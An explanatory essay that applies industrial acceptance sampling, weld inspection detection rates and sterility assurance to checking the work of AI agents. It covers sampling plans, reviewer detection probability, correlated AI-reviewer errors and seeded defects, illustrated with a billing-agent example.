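The rule is therefore a very weak way to find bad lots. According to Sperko (2005), in *Random radiography*, a footnote in the code warns that welds outside the sample may have defects, and that an owner who wants none must specify 100% radiography. The code requires 100% radiography for high-pressure piping and for piping under severe repeated stress, 20% for piping that carries lethal fluids, and only a visual check for piping that carries harmless fluids at low pressure.

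Sperko argues that random radiography gets the owner the contractor's "undivided attention". When welders know that any of their joints may be X-rayed, they spend more time cleaning, aligning and laying the first run, and supervisors choose welders more carefully. The X-rays have to happen while the work is going on, because weeks later they can't help anyone weld better. This is an experienced engineer's judgement rather than a measured effect, but it gives the rule a plausible purpose that isn't reflected in the 99.6% figure.

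The rule can also expose a poor welder over time. If an inspector X-rays one weld from each of ten lots, a welder with a 10% defect rate has a 65% chance of at least one failure. A supervisor can act on that failure without waiting for a full examination.

Sampling would improve an AI agent's work only if the people who maintain the workflow see the results quickly and fix the causes of defects. The agent won't take more care merely because engineers have decided to sample its work. Quick feedback also matters because a faulty prompt keeps producing defects until someone corrects it.

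Sperko also describes a dispute that an AI team could easily repeat. A contractor had divided a project into 35 to 40 lots, but after the work was finished, the owner claimed that every line on the piping list was a separate lot. That would have made about 450 lots and required far more X-rays. In another project, 18% of welds failed when the radiographer mistakenly used the criteria for severe repeated stress, and only 2% failed under the correct criteria. Both sides have to agree on what a lot is and what counts as a defect before the work begins.

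### Mood's objection

The main theoretical objection to acceptance sampling applies even if the sample is large and the inspection perfect. In 1943, the statistician Alexander Mood showed that when a process is stable, meaning that every output has the same chance of being defective regardless of the others, the number of defects in a random sample is independent of the number in the rest of the lot.

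At a defect rate of 1%, the 200 unread changes contain two defects on average, whether the engineers find none or three in the 50 they read. The changes are like 250 tosses of a biased coin, where the first 50 results don't affect the other 200.

Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory*, derives the result for a lot of N items and a sample of n. The number of defects in the lot, X, follows a binomial distribution, and drawing the sample picks out r of them at random. Combining the two steps shows that X − r, the number left in the rest, follows a binomial distribution with N − n items and probability p, whatever r is. The expected total is therefore

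E[X | r] = r + (N − n)p

The sample provides information about the whole lot because it is part of the lot. Barnett wrote the report to correct two authors who had concluded that the sample provides none. But the extra information concerns only the r defects the engineers have already found. Once they fix those, the customer's risk comes entirely from the 200 other changes.

This makes the company's plan look pointless for a stable agent. At 1%, the engineers inspect an average of 129 changes a week, and the escape rate is 0.48%. If they ignored the sample results and inspected 129 random changes every week, the escape rate would be the same. As Puntel puts it, when all lots have the same quality, the accepted ones are no better than the rejected ones.

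### Deming's all-or-none rule

If the sample can't guide what to do with the rest, the company should make the same decision for every change. The statistician W. Edwards Deming turned this into a simple rule. Let k₁ be the cost of inspecting one item and k₂ the cost of letting one defect escape. Inspecting an item costs k₁, and releasing it unread costs p·k₂ on average, so:

- If p is greater than k₁/k₂, inspect everything.
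- If p is less than k₁/k₂, inspect nothing.

Suppose reviewing a change costs $50 and an escaped billing defect costs $2,000. The break-even defect rate is 50/2,000, or 2.5%. The first two rows of this table show the weekly cost for agents with stable defect rates on either side of 2.5%. In the third row, the defect rate is 0.5% in nine weeks out of ten and 10% in the other week.

| Defect rate | Inspect none | Sample 50, accept on zero | Inspect all |
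|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | $5,000 | $8,870 | $12,500 |
| Always 4% | $20,000 | $13,280 | $12,500 |
| Usually 0.5%, sometimes 10% | $7,250 | $6,910 | $12,500 |

When the defect rate is constant, sampling is never the cheapest choice. It can still be a reasonable compromise for a company that doesn't know whether its defect rate is above or below the break-even point. At a defect rate of 4%, the sampling plan costs about 6% more than full inspection, while inspecting nothing costs 60% more.

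That uncertainty is the rule's main practical weakness. Puntel points out that the company needs an accurate estimate of p before it can decide whether to inspect, but getting that estimate requires inspection, and the company has to update the estimate as the process changes. The costs are also hard to estimate. An analyst who is unsure of k₂ may overestimate it to be safe, and the company then inspects everything.

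In several manufacturing cases that Papadakis analysed, factories that met the rule's conditions followed it, and full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. The goal was to improve the processes until full inspection could stop, but some never reached that point. Papadakis stresses that the rule holds only if somebody monitors the process continuously and no batch made while it was out of control reaches the inspector.

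### When quality varies

Mood's result no longer helps the company if the agent's defect rate changes from week to week. In the third row of the table, a clean sample reduces the chance that this is a bad week from 10% to less than 0.1%, while a sample with any defect raises it to 33%. The number of defects in the sample now helps predict the number in the rest of the batch, because both depend on that week's defect rate.

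The plan therefore puts inspection where it is most useful. Engineers read about 110 changes a week on average, and the escape rate is 0.28%. If they read the same number at random every week without holding back any lots, the escape rate would be 0.81%. Allowing one defect in the sample would further reduce the total weekly cost, from $6,910 to about $5,590, because fewer good weeks would fail.

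The classical plans were meant to protect against occasional bad lots. Hald (1978) explains in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes* that the plans include their restrictions to guard against outliers. Puntel likewise defends sampling by arguing that well-run processes sometimes go out of control and reliable suppliers sometimes have problems.

Deming's own account of stability strengthens this reply. *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (Deming, 1975) describes a stable process in manufacturing as an achievement, "not a natural state", which people reach by finding and removing special causes of variation one at a time. Few agent teams could show that they have done this. Models, prompts, tools and the mix of tasks all change, sometimes without the company's knowledge, so a constant defect rate is a poor default assumption.

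But Deming also warns that acceptance sampling "does not build quality that is not already there". Holding back a bad week's changes protects customers that week, but someone still has to find out what went wrong to prevent another bad week.

The same samples can help with that. Barnett notes that a company can plot the number of defects in each sample on a control chart, which shows when a result is too extreme to be ordinary chance. For samples of 50 from a process with a 1% defect rate, the usual limit of three standard deviations above the average is 2.6 defects, so three or more would trigger an investigation. Chance alone would trigger one in 1.4% of weeks. If the defect rate jumped to 5%, 46% of weeks would trigger one, so the company would take about two weeks on average to notice.

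A chart with this limit gives far fewer false alarms than the acceptance plan, which fails 39.5% of lots with a 1% defect rate. But the chart reacts more slowly, and customers receive the defects in the meantime. The company can use the acceptance plan to decide whether to release this week's changes and the chart to decide whether the agent has changed.

### Errors that come in clusters

Agents can make the same mistake many times in a row. If the billing agent reads an outdated tax table at the start of a session, every change it makes in that session may be wrong. Engineers learn little more about the agent from checking ten such changes than from checking one.

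Survey statisticians measure this with a design effect. If outputs come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two outputs in the same group, then n outputs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 1,000 outputs in groups of 50 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9, and the sample is worth about 169 independent outputs. A correlation of 0.1 may sound small. At an overall defect rate of 5%, it means that once engineers find one defect, the chance that another output from the same group is defective rises to 14.5%.

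If all 1,000 outputs were free of defects, the rule of three would normally put the upper limit on the defect rate at 0.3%. With only 169 independent outputs, the limit is about 1.8%. The adjustment is rough, and the company would have to get the correlation from earlier data, since a sample without defects can't show whether defects cluster.

Clustering is less of a problem when a company is judging one finished lot and samples at random from all of it. Suppose 1,000 changes come from 20 sessions of 50, and every change from one session is wrong. A random sample of 50 from the whole lot will include at least one bad change about 93% of the time. If engineers instead pick one session at random and read all 50 of its changes, they will miss the bad session 95% of the time. They may prefer to read a single session because its changes share a context and are quicker to understand together.

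Klie and colleagues make a similar point about labelled data for training AI. Their method assumes independent errors, so they recommend sampling whole sentences when labels within a sentence depend on each other, and whole images rather than single marked objects. A company can likewise treat a group of closely related changes as one item, as long as it samples many groups.

Even a well-spread sample is weaker evidence about future work than about the batch it came from. If bad tax tables cause most defects, the company needs to know how often they turn up, and 20 sessions give it only 20 chances to see one.

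### Getting more from each human judgement

Klie and colleagues found that deciding whether to accept a batch can take up to 50% fewer expert judgements than estimating its error rate with similar guarantees. In one version, double sampling, experts first check a small sample. They accept very good batches and reject very bad ones based on that sample, and take a second sample only when the result is doubtful.

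In a sequential test, the company decides after each output whether to stop or keep inspecting. Suppose it wants to distinguish a 1% defect rate from a 5% one. It keeps a running ratio of how likely the results so far are at 5% to how likely they are at 1%. Each defect multiplies the ratio by 5, and each sound output multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. With risks of 5% for rejecting the better agent and 10% for accepting the worse one, the company concludes that the rate is 5% if the ratio rises above 18, and 1% if it falls below about 0.105. Two defects among the first nine outputs are enough to conclude 5%, while concluding 1% takes 55 outputs if none are defective.

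AI judges can reduce the human work further if people measure the judges' errors. In prediction-powered inference, an AI judge scores every output, and experts check a random subset to correct the judge's overall defect rate. For example, the judge flags 5 of the 250 billing changes, or 2%. Engineers examine 50 of the changes at random and find two defects, while the judge had flagged only one of those 50. The judge's rate was therefore 2 percentage points too low on that subset, and adding those 2 points gives a corrected estimate of 4% for the lot.

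The number of human judgements saved depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. If the true defect rate is 5%, and they disagree on 2% of changes, equally often in each direction, one human judgement used with the AI scores is as informative as about 2.4 without them. If the judge never flags anything, the estimate would still be unbiased, but the company would need as many human judgements as it would without the scores.

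*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines AI scores with a sequential test. For each output in a fixed pool, the method, SCALE, chooses whether to consult an AI judge, an expert, or the judge first and then possibly an expert. An expert's verdict is worth getting when the judge's answer leaves a lot of doubt. Testing stops when there is enough evidence to choose between two defect rates. If the pool runs out first, a backup test decides.

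In numerical experiments that varied the price of human review, SCALE cost up to 36% less than using only experts or only AI, whichever was cheaper. The saving reached 39% in experiments that required lower error risks. It was largest when expert judgements were moderately expensive and nearly disappeared when one source was clearly better value.

The basic version requires the company to know how the judge's answers relate to the truth. If it doesn't, the judge and experts must first score the same pilot sample, and the method then allows for the uncertainty in the estimate from that sample. The company would need a new pilot whenever the judge's model changes.

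### A proposal for agent teams

In July 2026, the engineer Tian Pan proposed using the factory tables for AI agents. According to tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, most teams review whatever looks important, so they don't know what share of the work they check and wouldn't notice if the defect rate doubled. Pan suggests drawing each lot from a single workflow, such as a week's software-library updates, because different workflows have different defect rates. If a lot fails, people review everything left in it and audit the workflow's recent releases.

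This is one engineer's view, without a trial to show how well the method works. The advice about lots is sound, and even a simple random sample would give many teams their first measured defect rate. But Pan's description of the fit with manufacturing as "almost embarrassingly direct" seems too optimistic. The standard tables assume independent defects and a long series of comparable lots, but agents' errors can cluster and their models change often.

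Many software teams also release changes within minutes. If they held each lot until its sample was complete, they might wait a week. If they release first and sample later, they can still undo bad changes and repair the agent, but customers will already have received the defects. Smaller lots would shorten the wait, but a daily lot of 50 billing changes would need nearly full inspection to get the same protection as a sample of 50 from a large lot.

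Pan suggests an AQL of 4% for cosmetic problems in documentation and 0.1% for incorrect refund decisions. Different limits for different kinds of harm make sense, but an AQL of 0.1% doesn't guarantee that at most 0.1% of refunds are wrong. The 50-change plan would suit that AQL by the usual standard, because it passes 95.1% of lots in which 0.1% of refunds are wrong. But it would also pass 60.5% of lots in which 1% are wrong. For refunds, the company should first decide which defect rate it must reject, then choose a sample large enough to reject lots at that rate reliably.

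## Inspecting every output, and what inspectors miss

The billing company may decide to have engineers inspect every refund change. The escape rate is then p(1 − d), so the company needs to know the detection probability, d. Weld inspectors have been measuring their own detection probability for decades, and some of their methods also work for agents.

### Detection as a curve

NDT engineers don't give an inspection method a single d. They plot the probability of detection against the size of the flaw, because inspectors miss most tiny cracks and find most large ones. A common formula for the curve is

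POD(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(A + B·a))

where a is the flaw size, and engineers choose A and B to fit the results of trials. Suppose A is −2 and B is 1 per millimetre. An inspector then finds 27% of 1 mm cracks, 50% of 2 mm cracks and 95% of 5 mm cracks.

The curve never quite reaches 100%. According to AFGROW, a website on crack growth in aircraft, inspectors can miss a flaw of any practical size. Aircraft engineers therefore describe an inspection by the crack size it finds 90% of the time, which is 4.2 mm in this example.

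In the escape-rate formula, d is the average of this curve over the flaws present, so it depends on which flaws those are. If half the cracks are 1 mm and half are 5 mm, d is 61%. If the welders then stop making the large cracks, d falls to 27%, even though the inspector is no worse.

The same can happen with agents. If a new automatic test removes the obvious billing errors, the engineers will find a smaller share of the rest. Billing errors also have no measurable size that shows how hard they are to spot, so the company can't plot d against size. It can only measure d separately for different kinds of defect, such as rounding errors and double charges.

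### Finding 29 of 29

NASA requires a demonstrated detection rate for inspections of metal parts whose fracture could endanger a crewed spacecraft. The inspection must be shown, with 95% confidence, to find at least 90% of flaws of the relevant size (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021, *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*). One accepted way to show this is for the inspector to find every flaw in a set of at least 29 specimens with flaws of that size.

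The number comes from the zero-failure formula used earlier for clean trials. An inspector who finds exactly 90% of such flaws has a 4.7% chance (0.9^29) of finding 29 in a row, just under the 5% risk that NASA accepts. With 28 flaws, the chance would be 5.2%. A test that allows one miss needs 46 flaws.

Good inspectors often fail this test, which requires finding all 29 flaws. An inspector who finds 95% of flaws has only a 23% chance of passing, and one who finds 98% has a 56% chance. A pass applies only to the inspector, method and flaw size tested.

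The test also needs specimens without flaws, because an inspector who called everything defective would find 100% of the flaws. NASA requires a measured rate of false calls but sets no maximum. Koshti and colleagues use a maximum of 1%, with 95% confidence, in their examples. A code reviewer who approves or rejects each change would have to review 299 sound changes without a false call to demonstrate that rate.

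Making 29 realistic flaws is often difficult, so Koshti and colleagues developed a method that can use as few as ten. It uses the strength of the signal from each flaw instead of just recording a hit or a miss. An AI reviewer's risk score for each change is similar to signal strength. But the method assumes that larger flaws give stronger signals, and we can't assume that an AI reviewer's score rises with the seriousness of a billing error.

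Detection figures also go out of date. For standard radiography, NASA lets engineers assume that inspectors can find flaws above certain sizes. According to NASA, those sizes still come from film tests done five decades ago, although X-ray equipment has since become fully digital. A company that measured d for an AI reviewer would have to repeat the test far more often, because the model may change within months.

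### What X-rays and ultrasound find

A radiograph shows how much radiation gets through the steel. A round gas pore leaves less metal in the way, so it shows as a dark spot from any direction. A flat flaw, such as a crack or an unfused area, shows clearly only if the beam runs along it.

Suppose the 20 mm butt weld has an unfused area 5 mm deep, with a gap of 0.05 mm between the two faces. A beam that runs along the gap passes through 5 mm less steel, a quarter of the thickness. A beam at 10 degrees to the gap passes through only about 0.3 mm less, and a beam straight across it passes through 0.05 mm less, or 0.25% of the thickness. As the angle increases, the contrast on the film almost disappears.

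*Technical Basis for Substituting Ultrasonic Testing for Radiographic Testing* (2017), from EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, reports that a crack angled more than 10 degrees away from the radiographic beam will probably not show on the image. Unfused areas in a weld often lie along the sloping edge of the plate, so a beam pointing straight down may miss them. Inspectors can improve their chances of finding these areas by aiming the beam along the slope.

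The 10-degree figure is too pessimistic for some large flaws. Munns and Schneider (1999) report on a study of 19 flat flaws, 14 to 52 mm deep, in thick steel plates. The researchers took 132 radiographs at angles of up to 60 degrees, and two qualified radiographers examined each one. Flaws with wider gaps remained visible at larger angles.

Munns and Schneider compared the results with a model that converts each flaw into a step in the thickness of the steel and compares that step with the thinnest test wire visible on the same radiograph. When an improved version of the model predicted that a flaw would be visible, the radiographers found it more than 96% of the time. They also found some flaws that the model predicted they would miss, mainly because real cracks are rough and the model treats them as smooth slots.

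Ultrasound works differently. It sends sound into the steel and picks up echoes, so it is generally better at finding flat flaws. Moran, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2010), in *Replacement of Radiography with Ultrasonics for the Nondestructive Inspection of Welds*, reviewed trials of both methods for the US nuclear regulator. Two of the trials gave these detection rates:

| Flaws | Ultrasound | Radiography |
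|---|---|---|
| Lack of fusion in 19 mm pipe | 63% by hand, 100% automated | Not in this trial |
| Welds that did not reach full depth, same pipe | 77% by hand, 100% automated | Not in this trial |
| Cracks a quarter of the way through a pipe wall | Over 80% | Over 85% |
| Cracks 2.5% of the way through | About 60% | About 55% |

The figures for cracks come from the best teams in their trial, so ordinary teams probably found fewer. Moran and colleagues also warn against comparing trials directly, because the steels, shapes and equipment differed. The 100% scores mean only that automated ultrasound missed nothing in one trial.

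Ultrasound can also miss flaws, particularly smooth, flat ones tilted more than about 15 degrees from the best angle. In one trial, radiography was better at finding cracks that ran across the weld, because the ultrasound operators' procedure wasn't suited to such cracks. Using both methods can therefore help, because one may reveal flaws that the other misses.

### Certified inspectors on difficult joints

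The UK's Health and Safety Executive tested how well ordinary certified inspectors perform. In the trial, 20 ultrasound operators with an average of 15 years' experience examined test pieces modelled on industrial equipment (Bainbridge and McGrath, 2001, in *Non-Destructive Testing*).

On a simple vessel weld, 95% to 100% of the operators found each of the three defects. The 16 operators who inspected most of the pieces found between 30% and 70% of the full set of 20 defects, averaging 56%. Many of the joints had awkward shapes that produced confusing echoes, and some defects were very small. The operators made few false calls.

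The trial also included a test piece that the procedure did not cover. Its walls were 7 mm thick, and the standard behind the procedure applied only to walls 8 mm or thicker. The operators' certificates were valid, but their general qualification did not show that they could inspect that particular joint.

Bainbridge and McGrath attribute missed defects to weak signals, to defects so short that an operator could miss them in a moment's inattention, and to human causes such as fatigue, poor training and poor motivation. They recommend practice on realistic specimens and, for complex shapes, several independent inspections.

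The rules EPRI describes for replacing X-rays with ultrasound on some nuclear pipe welds require separate tests of the inspection procedure and the inspector. The procedure must find every flaw of relevant size in a set of at least 30. An inspector must find only 80%, in a test about a third as long. With ten flaws, an inspector whose true detection rate is 60% would find at least eight about 17% of the time.

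The procedure's perfect score is also a poor estimate of d in ordinary use, because its developers may take the test, learn what they missed, improve the procedure and try again. This is a sensible way to develop a method, but measuring the result requires fresh defects. The same applies to a company that tunes an AI reviewer's instructions on known defects.

### People checking an agent's code

The closest equivalent to a weld trial for people reviewing agent work is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026), in which 36 people each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code with a defect that failed the automatic checks in two, and code with a silent defect that passed the checks in two. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

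Participants readily noticed a defect when a failed check pointed it out, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly as high when they left a defect in as when they fixed it.

Most participants did try to check the code, and the researchers traced how far each attempt got:

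| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two of the 28 defects without following this path. The biggest drop came when people checked the wrong thing. For instance, they reran the example from the instructions or asked the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for. In five cases, a participant produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

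One task closely resembles the billing company's work. The agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in this task, the highest rate of the six, and 8% in the hardest task.

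Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of that gap may be time spent on the repair.

Feedback may also have helped. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They targeted their extra checks better but did not make them more often. Practice could explain part of the improvement.

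Alertness after a visible failure seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct output came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The 39% is a value of d for this study's conditions, not for code review in general. The tasks were short, the stakes were low, most participants were not advanced programmers, and the researchers chose the defects. Professional reviewers who know the code might do much better. But real changes are often larger and harder to follow, and two-thirds of the outputs in this study had a defect, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than they would in daily work.

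*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes than human-written ones. These answers are self-reports, and the paper also describes a less encouraging experiment, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

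### Rare defects are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for target objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% of the images did.

Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013) added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. They spread the cases out so that cancer remained rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later examined the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers.

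A reviewer's d therefore depends partly on the defect rate, p. If the billing company tests its engineers on a set in which half the changes are defective, it will probably overestimate the share of defects they catch in production. At the radiologists' rates, reviewers would miss 12% of defects in the test and 30% in production.

Code review differs from searching an image, and a reviewer who runs tests may be less prone to this effect than one who only reads. But a reviewer still has to decide when to stop looking, and after hundreds of sound changes in a row, they have little reason to continue.

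### AI reviewers and shared errors

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and it is inexpensive enough to read every output. Its detection rate and false alarms still need to be measured. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave AI models 83 published papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were among the 91.

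Those figures are for a model from early 2025, and current models are far more capable. Some of the errors counted as false alarms may have been real ones that nobody had listed. The study is still a useful warning that an AI reviewer can report many problems while missing most of the known ones.

False-alarm figures vary greatly with the task. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, mentioned earlier, only 12% of the detector's flags were false alarms, meaning that the flagged answer was right. NASA's false-call rate measures something different, the share of sound items that an inspector flags. A company needs to know which of the two a vendor is quoting. A reviewer who wrongly flags 5% of sound changes will raise 48 false alarms among 960 sound changes, however many real defects the reviewer finds.

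The same AI product often writes and reviews a code change. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 agent-written pull requests with at least one AI review. In 208,145 of them, or 84%, the product that wrote the change also reviewed it. One product can run several models, so the same model did not necessarily do both. The researchers measured the number of comments and the speed of reviews, which can't show how many defects the reviewers missed.

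A reviewer may share the author's misunderstanding. If an agent reads "refund" in a specification as something another system handles, a reviewer based on the same model may read it that way too and approve the code.

Using a different company's model may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The study used mostly exam-style questions, so the exact figure may not apply to code reviews.

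#### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each find 70% of defects. If their misses are independent, both miss a given defect with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they always miss the same defects, the second reviewer adds nothing and 30% still get through. In between, with a correlation of ρ between their misses,

share that both miss = 0.09 + 0.21ρ

The misses can overlap even if neither reviewer influences the other, simply because some defects are harder. Suppose each reviewer finds 95% of the easy half and 45% of the hard half, which averages 70%. Both then miss 0.25% of the easy defects and 30.25% of the hard ones, or about 15% overall. The table applies each case to 1,000 billing changes, 40 of them defective:

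| How the misses overlap | Both miss | Defective changes released |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9% | 3.6 |
| Half the defects easy, half hard | 15% | 6.1 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 19.5% | 7.8 |
| Identical | 30% | 12 |

The British ultrasound trial showed the same pattern. Two of the defects were found by every operator, but three others were each found by only one. A second operator would have helped catch defects missed through lapses of attention, but would seldom have found those three.

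A weaker reviewer can therefore be the better choice for a second inspection. If the first reviewer finds 70% of defects, a second who finds only 50%, including half of those the first misses, raises the combined detection rate to 85%. The rate stays at 70% if the second reviewer finds the same 70% of defects as the first. To measure how much a second reviewer adds, the company has to test both reviewers on the same defects and count how many they both miss.

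A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of correct changes, engineers have to look into 19% of those changes when the false alarms are independent, but only 10% when both reviewers flag the same ones. Two different kinds of reviewers therefore tend to catch more defects than two similar ones, but create more work.

### Planting defects to measure detection

As with welds, d can't be calculated from the reject rate alone. A company can estimate it by planting known defects, called seeded defects, among ordinary outputs and measuring the share of them that reviewers find.

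Suppose the billing company plants 40 defects over several months, and its reviewers find 28, or 70%. With so few planted defects, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 83%. If the reviewers also find 14 real defects in 1,000 ordinary changes, those changes probably contained about 20 (14/0.7), and the reviewers missed about 6. The uncertainty in the detection rate alone means they could have missed between 3 and 12.

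The company has to hide the planted defects from the reviewers, keep a list of them and remove every one before release. It also has to plant them slowly, because if it put all 40 into one week's 250 changes, defects would no longer be rare and the reviewers would probably become more alert. The breast-screening study added its 100 cases over nine months for this reason.

The main weakness of planted defects is that they may not resemble real ones. In welding, real cracks were easier to see on X-rays than the smooth slots in the model that Munns and Schneider tested. But in an ultrasound trial that Moran and colleagues reviewed, cracks caused by repeated heating were harder to find than machined notches. Weld inspectors can sometimes correct for the difference because engineers can measure how the signals from artificial and natural flaws compare, but there is no such conversion for code.

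The choice of planted defects can also determine how good reviewers appear. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the defects, depending on the task. A company could therefore conclude that its reviewers were good or nearly useless, depending on whether it planted only defects like the easiest or only defects like the hardest.

Copying past defects from the company's own records is probably the best option. They come from the same agent and the same kind of work, so they should be more realistic than invented errors. But the records contain only defects that somebody noticed, so the estimate will probably be too high for the kinds that nobody notices. An AI reviewer may also have seen old defects in its training data or instructions, so the company should test it on new variants.

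### Near-perfect checks for a stated property

Some checks have a d close to 100%, but only for one precisely stated property. The strongest is a formal proof, in which a program called a proof checker verifies every logical step. If the checker accepts a proof that some code never reads outside its memory, the code will never do so, as long as the checker works and the proof describes the code and machine correctly.

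Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a project with the company Theorem used Claude to write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it found.

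This changes how much effort inspection takes, because nobody needs to trust the AI that wrote the proof. An agent can try thousands of wrong proofs and a sound checker will reject them all, so retries don't carry the risk they do with an ordinary verifier. However, a failed attempt isn't evidence of a defect, because the property may be true but hard to prove.

The proven properties are narrow. The proofs about one library for RISC-V chips show that test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They cover only programs that do one thing at a time, and they don't show that the programs give the right answer.

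In a larger example, from mathematics, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026. According to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% came with proof code that a computer can check. That left nearly 400 that needed some other kind of inspection. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

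Those three withdrawals show a limit of proof checking only if the papers had such code and the checker accepted it. If they had no code, the error is an example of what full checking would catch, because a checker rejects a step with a wrong sign. If the checker accepted the code, the error would have to be in something it doesn't check. For example, the formal statement might have had the wrong sign, or the written paper might have claimed something different from what the code proved.

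The same problem can affect billing software. Suppose the company, to prevent overpaid refunds, asks for a proof that a customer's balance never falls below zero. Code that ignores refunds meets this requirement, because the balance then only goes up. The checker would accept a correct proof, and customers would still pay for things they had returned.

Someone therefore has to inspect the property. It may be only one line instead of several hundred, but the reviewer has to notice what is missing as well as what is wrong. In this case, a second property would expose the defect by requiring that a charge followed by an equal refund leave the balance unchanged.

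## What happens when defects are rare

The rarer an agent's defects are, the more outputs experts have to judge before a clean record means much. The zero-failure formula, which gave 59 clean outputs for a 5% limit, gives these numbers at 95% confidence:

| Limit on the defect rate | Clean outputs needed | Time at 1,000 outputs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | Under a day |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3 days |
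| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30 days |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 8.2 years |

An agent producing 1,000 outputs a day would therefore need a month of faultless work to support a limit of 0.01% on its defect rate. Experts would have to check every output, which would take about 60,000 hours at two hours per judgement. The billing agent makes only 1,000 changes a month, so it would need two and a half years, and the model's provider might well retire the model before then.

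As in smaller trials, a good agent would often fail. One with a true defect rate of 0.005%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing.

The experts' own mistakes become a problem too. If they wrongly call one sound output in 1,000 defective, they will report about 30 false defects in 30,000 outputs, and even a perfect agent will almost certainly fail.

### False alarms outnumber defects

Inspecting every output avoids the need to prove a low defect rate, but when defects are rare, most of the outputs reviewers flag may be sound. Suppose an agent produces 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are defective. Reviewers find 90% of the defects and wrongly flag 2% of the sound outputs. They therefore flag 2,088 outputs, of which 90 are defective.

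The same reviewers would do much better with a worse agent:

| Defect rate | Real defects flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,500 | 1,900 | 70% |
| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 2,000 | 0.4% |

If an engineer needs half an hour to look into each flag, finding one real defect takes about 12 hours at a defect rate of 0.1% and 112 hours at 0.01%. The engineer may also start dismissing flags too quickly, since people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare.

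A second check of the flagged outputs can help. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it cuts the false alarms from 1,998 to 40 but also discards nine of the 90 real defects. More false alarms may remain in practice, because both reviewers may wrongly flag code that is correct but looks odd.

### How sterile medicines meet a one-in-a-million standard

Makers of sterile medicines have dealt with very rare defects for decades. According to *Sterilization and Sterility Assurance of Compendial Articles*, a chapter of the US Pharmacopeia, injectable products sterilised in their final container should have at most a one-in-a-million chance of containing a living microbe.

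The traditional sterility test can't show this. A laboratory puts samples from a batch into a nutrient medium and waits to see whether anything grows. If it tests 20 units, a batch with 1% of its units contaminated will pass 82% of the time even if the medium can grow every kind of microbe, which it may not. For both reasons, the European Commission's *Annex 17* (2018), a guideline on releasing medicines, treats the test as able to detect only major failures.

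Regulators therefore allow parametric release for some products. The maker releases a batch based on records of a validated process, such as the sterilisation temperature, pressure and time, without testing the finished product for sterility.

The one-in-a-million figure comes from measuring how fast heat kills microbes. Suppose each minute of steam at 121 °C kills 90% of the microbes present, and each unit starts with 100. After eight minutes, the average number of survivors per unit is 100 × 0.1⁸, or one in a million. Technicians can measure the kill rate on large numbers of test microbes, so nobody has to examine a million units. They also put temperature sensors inside the products to check that heat reaches every part of the load.

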